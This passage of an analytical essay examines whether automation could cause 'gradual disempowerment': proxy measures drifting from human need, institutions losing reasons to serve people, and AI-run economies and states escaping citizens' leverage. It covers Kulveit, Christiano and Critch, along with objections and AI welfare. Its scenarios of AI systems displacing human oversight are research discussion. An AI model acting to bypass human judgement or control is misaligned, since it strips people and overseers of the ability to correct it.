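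Automation would distort some of the UN's areas more than others. Health and life satisfaction are measured in people directly, so running a server hall cannot in itself raise them. Indicators of work could fail in the same ways as unemployment, and the value of machinery, one of the forms of capital in the group's fourth area, rises with automation by definition. Life satisfaction surveys are also reliable only if people answer them, and a survey carried out entirely online may collect answers from AI agents, particularly if it pays respondents.

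### Checking the proxy against real people

Most institutions will keep using proxies, because a traffic signal or a grid operator cannot interview anyone before acting. What they can do is check between decisions whether the proxy still follows people. An AI system that allocates aid, power or services could work within this procedure:

1. Write down the target, the proxy and the relationship expected between them, such as 1.5 people per car.
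2. Set aside a minimum for everyone before optimising the rest.
3. At regular intervals, have staff visit or call a random sample of people, including people whom the system turned down. Draw the sample from a list that does not depend on the proxy.
4. Compare actual need among people with the same score, separately for each important group.
5. If the gap exceeds a limit set in advance, stop optimising the proxy, return to a simpler rule such as equal shares per person, and have staff investigate.
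6. Let anyone appeal to a named official who can overrule the system immediately.

The third step matters most. An agency that checks only the people it helps will find those who did not need help, but it will not find the people in need whom it missed. If it uses phone records to find poor households and also draws its sample from phone numbers, the sample will exclude everyone without a phone.

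Suppose that when a cash programme starts, 10% of the households it rejects are in need. Each quarter, staff visit 400 rejected households. If the true rate stays at 10%, the result will usually fall within about three percentage points of it, so the agency treats anything above 13% as a warning. If staff later find that 64 of the 400 households are in need, or 16%, the proxy has probably become worse.

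False alarms become common when an agency checks many groups. If each of 20 groups has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm each quarter, at least one will occur in about 40% of quarters. The agency can visit a second sample before retraining anything, but it should protect people in the affected group in the meantime. Comparing groups is still worthwhile because an average can look fine while one group does badly, as happened with the hospital cost tool.

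The survey can fail as well. People who work long hours or distrust officials may not open the door, and if the agency ignores them, its benchmark will miss them just as its proxy does. Companies might also change their behaviour if they knew which sites inspectors would visit, so the agency should keep the sample secret.

Appeals can reveal mistakes that a sample of 400 would miss, such as one that affects a single house with a breathing machine. But errors can be common even when few people appeal. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the agency had sent many notices to online accounts that people no longer checked.

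## Whether activity without people still serves people

Sampling rejected households and hearing appeals helps only if an agency's leaders want to find the people they have missed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why they might not always want to. It argues that governments and companies have served people reasonably well because they needed workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As machines take over these roles, institutions lose that reason to serve people. People could then permanently lose their influence over society, and might even die out, without any AI system seizing power.

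### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also steer institutions by being necessary, since no company or government has ever been able to operate without people. Kulveit and colleagues think that being necessary may matter even more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

In the economy, the process starts when a company replaces staff with software that costs less, is easy to copy and isn't subject to payroll taxes or safety rules. Competitors have to follow. Companies also let software make decisions about investment and suppliers, because waiting for a person's approval slows them down. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to have soon, so fewer people can do the work. As wages shrink relative to output, people make up less of the market,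 and companies turn to customers with more to spend, including other automated companies.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but direct less and less of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's share of spending falls from 70% to 20%. People's total consumption rises from 70 to 200. But if the electricity supply only doubles, from 100 to 200, and every buyer spends the same fraction of its budget on power, people's electricity falls from 70 to 40.

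Wages might give little warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task.

The argument about the state has three parts. Governments that rely on taxes from skilled workers have a reason to build schools and protect rights, but they would have less reason if AI companies paid most of the tax. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to the population they come from, but automated weapons and surveillance would not need their consent. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, citizens may no longer understand it well enough to challenge it.

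Fixing one problem can worsen another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford to live, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden.

These arguments give reasons to expect a loss of influence, but they don't measure one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step needs its own evidence. People can delegate a great deal and still keep the right to take decisions back, a replacement for the machines, and institutions able to make the change. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to reverse it.

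### Oil money and AI money

The closest thing to a historical test is the *rentier state*, a country whose government lives mainly on outside income such as oil revenue. Such a government hardly needs to tax its citizens and can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments funded by AI profits would become similarly unresponsive to their citizens.

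Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the same comparison and quote a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is labour's share, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, halving labour's share from 56% to 28% lowers the maximum from about 44% of GDP to 25%. A government that wanted to spend more would need another source of money.

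Research on oil gives the comparison only partial support. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed countries over long periods, found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Badly governed countries may depend on oil because they never developed other industries. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

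AI could be more dangerous than oil in one respect, because it could replace the human soldiers and officials an oil-rich ruler still needs. But AI revenue will arrive first in countries with long-established courts and elections, which many oil states lacked. Ireland could provide early evidence, since its budget already relies on corporation tax from multinationals. If Irish spending followed voters' wishes less closely as these receipts grew, the comparison with oil would look stronger.

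Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI services that final consumers would pay at the point of sale. One advantage, which they do not stress, is that the government would earn more when people could afford more. But this would work only as long as people did most of the consuming. Irwin and colleagues set aside a later stage in which AI systems also consume, because only the most extreme forecasts include it.

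### Earlier warnings

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the end point as a civilisation with highly advanced technology and rapid growth but nobody conscious left to enjoy it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. In the terms of the first section, A would be very large and H would be zero.

In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagined how an economy might come to run without people. A battery company replaces its inventor and chief executive with software and its workers with robots, and each change raises profits. Then an automated fund buys the company, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies instead of into parents' cars. At the extreme, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to mine more steel. If a robot produces 12 tonnes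 of steel before it wears out and a new one takes 10 tonnes to build, the number of robots doubles about every four generations, even if neither company sells anything to a person.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), connected the danger to measurement. He argued that machine learning makes it easier to get what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper, than what they want, such as less crime or real control over resources. People correct the proxies for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to see what needs correcting. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that this scenario is likely, noting that it requires a much larger gap between easy and hard goals for machine learning than for human institutions.

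*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that AI systems have improved rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote for open-ended research tasks. This is some evidence for Christiano's premise, but it does not show that people will be unable to correct the results.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web" of automated companies that supply one another with materials, machines and power until they need nothing from anyone else. Companies that automate and trade with other automated companies are faster, so they displace the rest, and eventually none of them has a commercial reason to protect people. No single person or AI system causes the resulting disaster.

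### How a broken measure can hide neglect

These arguments combine the claim that measures stop reflecting how people are doing with the claim that institutions lose their reason to act on what they know. The two claims need different evidence.

A simple model shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose need and its proxy each have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. When need rises by one unit, the proxy rises by r on average. An official who knows the proxy is imperfect infers r units of need from each unit of the proxy. If the institution meets a fraction w of the need its officials infer, help rises on average by wr² for each unit of real need.

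| | r | w | Help per unit of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good measure, full concern | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Poor measure, full concern | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Good measure, little concern | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Poor measure, little concern | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Someone waiting for help could not tell the two middle rows apart. An institution that had lost interest could blame its data, and voters who relied on the same data might not object. If GDP and employment looked healthy, few people would suspect a problem.

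Improving the measure in the last row would raise help from 0.08 to 0.25, still less than a third of the original level. Better information does not restore *leverage*, the ability to impose consequences on an institution for ignoring people. A strike works because the employer loses output, but an accurate map of hungry households does not give them anything to withhold. The same limit applies to the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. People could use these indicators to see that they were losing influence, but somebody would still need the power to respond.

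Researchers can distinguish a lack of information from a loss of concern by giving an institution better information and watching what it does. The maker of the hospital cost tool repeated the analysis on its own data and helped test a new target, so a lack of information was at least part of the problem there. If agencies increasingly failed to act on clear evidence of unmet need, that would suggest a loss of concern.

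### Who owns the machines and buys from them

Economists have a good reason to doubt that an economy could stop serving people. Somebody owns every machine, and companies invest because they expect somebody to buy. Alexander raised this objection himself. The first companies had to sell to people and later ones sold to those companies, so people should remain the final customers and the "stockholders of last resort", however long the chain becomes. Bryan Caplan, reviewing Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* for Econlib (2016), argued that robots would dominate people no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders today.

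Competition does not obviously stop automated companies from serving people. An automated company that serves its shareholders can join Critch's production web, trade as efficiently as the other companies and still pay its profits to people.

But Alexander worried that if a hundred layers of companies separated a mine from any consumer, and each served the next slightly imperfectly, the mine might end up serving the consumer very badly. If each layer's goals had a correlation of 0.99 with the next layer's, and the errors were independent, the correlation across all hundred would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Markets correct some of these errors, since a company that makes useless products loses customers, but only according to what customers can pay.

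Ownership may also protect only some people. If a thousand families own the machines, people still own them, as the objection requires, but everyone else has no claim on the output. Even owners can lose their position. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also last only as long as somebody enforces them.

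Statisticians could test the objection by following sales to the final buyer and profits to the final owner. They would learn little from a single year, because companies building data centres today may intend to serve people later. It would be much more worrying if automated companies kept reinvesting for decades while households received a shrinking share of the profits and bought a shrinking share of the output.

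### Empty buildings that people rely on

Pumping stations and some data centres serve people who never visit them, so activity without people on site may just be ordinary specialisation.

That objection to counting occupants is sound, but it does not show which empty buildings serve anyone. Owners can nearly always describe some distant benefit, so the best evidence comes from interruptions. When a site stops for maintenance or because of a fault, investigators can count how many people lose a service, how soon, and whether another site takes over. They have to keep counting long enough to catch delayed effects, because a closed fertiliser plant may hurt nobody for months and then raise the price of food. A site that could stop for a year with no effect beyond its owner's finances would have a weak claim to power during a shortage.

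### Votes without jobs

Pensioners are the most encouraging precedent for a society without work. Most have no employer to strike against and few will serve in an army, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Pensioners vote, and politicians who cut their benefits tend to lose support. People without jobs would also have more time for politics.

Pensioners are a less reassuring precedent than they seem, because they live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and many of those workers are their children. The officials who count the votes and the police who would have to enforce the cancellation of an election are also people with parents of their own. A government with automated police might not need anyone's cooperation to ignore an election result.

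Elections could also continue but matter less. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. Each time officials bypass that judgement, people get less practice at using it. Eventually, voters and ministers still have formal authority but have lost the expertise to contest what AI systems decide.

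Researchers could test this prediction after a change of government by checking whether the budgets and services that AI systems help to run change in the direction voters chose. They could also record how often ministers reject an AI recommendation, and what happens when they do. If elections continued to change policy as much as before while employment fell, the case for gradual disempowerment would be considerably weaker.

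### How quickly institutions adapt

Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. An AI system might find a promising drug quickly, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they want society to become more resilient instead of relying only on well-behaved AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) similarly argues that adoption lags far behind invention where safety matters.

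People can also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that slows it, such as organised opposition. People's expectations of AI may affect events before the technology does, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička does not find this comforting, because major social conflict could result.

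There are already signs of adaptation. Texas gave critical gas facilities their own designation after the 2021 blackouts, and eight American states restricted or repealed data centre subsidies in 2026. But voters and legislators still had leverage when they made those corrections, and the problems were visible in deaths or budgets. A country that requires human approval for important decisions may also fall behind competitors that do not, so Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

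Slow adoption helps only if people use the time to preserve their ability to intervene. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies that replace junior staff save money at once but stop training the experts they will need later. The savings appear in their accounts, but companies may not notice the shortage of experts until something fails.

Current evidence does not settle the matter. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. These employees may still be in control, or they may be watching decisions they no longer make. Companies could find out by hiding deliberate errors in the AI's work and recording how many the supervisors catch and overrule. They could also practise running essential services without AI. If staff managed this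 each year, people would be adapting fast enough to keep up with automation, but not if each exercise took longer than the last.

### Needing people did not always protect them

Kulveit and colleagues may also overstate how much being needed protected people in the past. Slave owners and feudal lords badly needed workers and coerced them. After the Black Death made labour scarce, wages rose in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened serfdom. Governments have also fought wars and committed genocide with millions of workers and soldiers. Many societies care for severely disabled people who will never pay taxes. Being needed therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for good treatment.

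Kulveit and colleagues concede much of this and claim only that societies have been "fairly aligned" with what people want. They reply that the need for people limited how bad things could become. A regime that starved its workers and soldiers eventually weakened itself, whereas an automated one might not. This claim is narrower and easier to defend than the claim that needing labour made rulers kind.

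Historians could test this argument by comparing how long harmful regimes lasted when they depended on their victims' work and when they did not. They could also look at what happened to groups after employers stopped needing them. If laws and moral beliefs usually kept protecting these groups, automation would be less threatening than the argument implies. If protection usually disappeared within a generation, people would have reason to secure stronger rights while employers and governments still need them.

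### If some AI systems matter too

So far, only people's needs have counted. If some AI systems have *welfare*, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, then an automated site, or Bostrom's deserted Disneyland, may have inhabitants who deserve consideration. Counting only humans would then leave them out.

Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status. In August 2025 it let some of them end conversations with persistently abusive users, but only in rare, extreme cases. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In a 2025 essay on AI that merely seems conscious, he called work on model welfare premature and dangerous, partly because it could deepen users' delusions and their dependence on chatbots.

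Even if Anthropic's doubts proved justified, megawatts and transactions would measure AI welfare no better than they measure human need. It is unclear whether a thousand copies of one model would count as a thousand beings or as one, or whether pausing them during a power cut would harm them, since an operator can restart a stored model.

Suleyman's two arguments require different evidence. Whether AI systems can suffer depends partly on unresolved theories of consciousness, but researchers could check whether a model's statements about its own states match what they find inside it, and whether it still produces those statements when trained without such language. Whether concern for AI welfare harms users is easier to test. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to chatbots that differ only in whether they present themselves as having welfare, then compare how dependent the volunteers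 become and what they believe about the chatbot.
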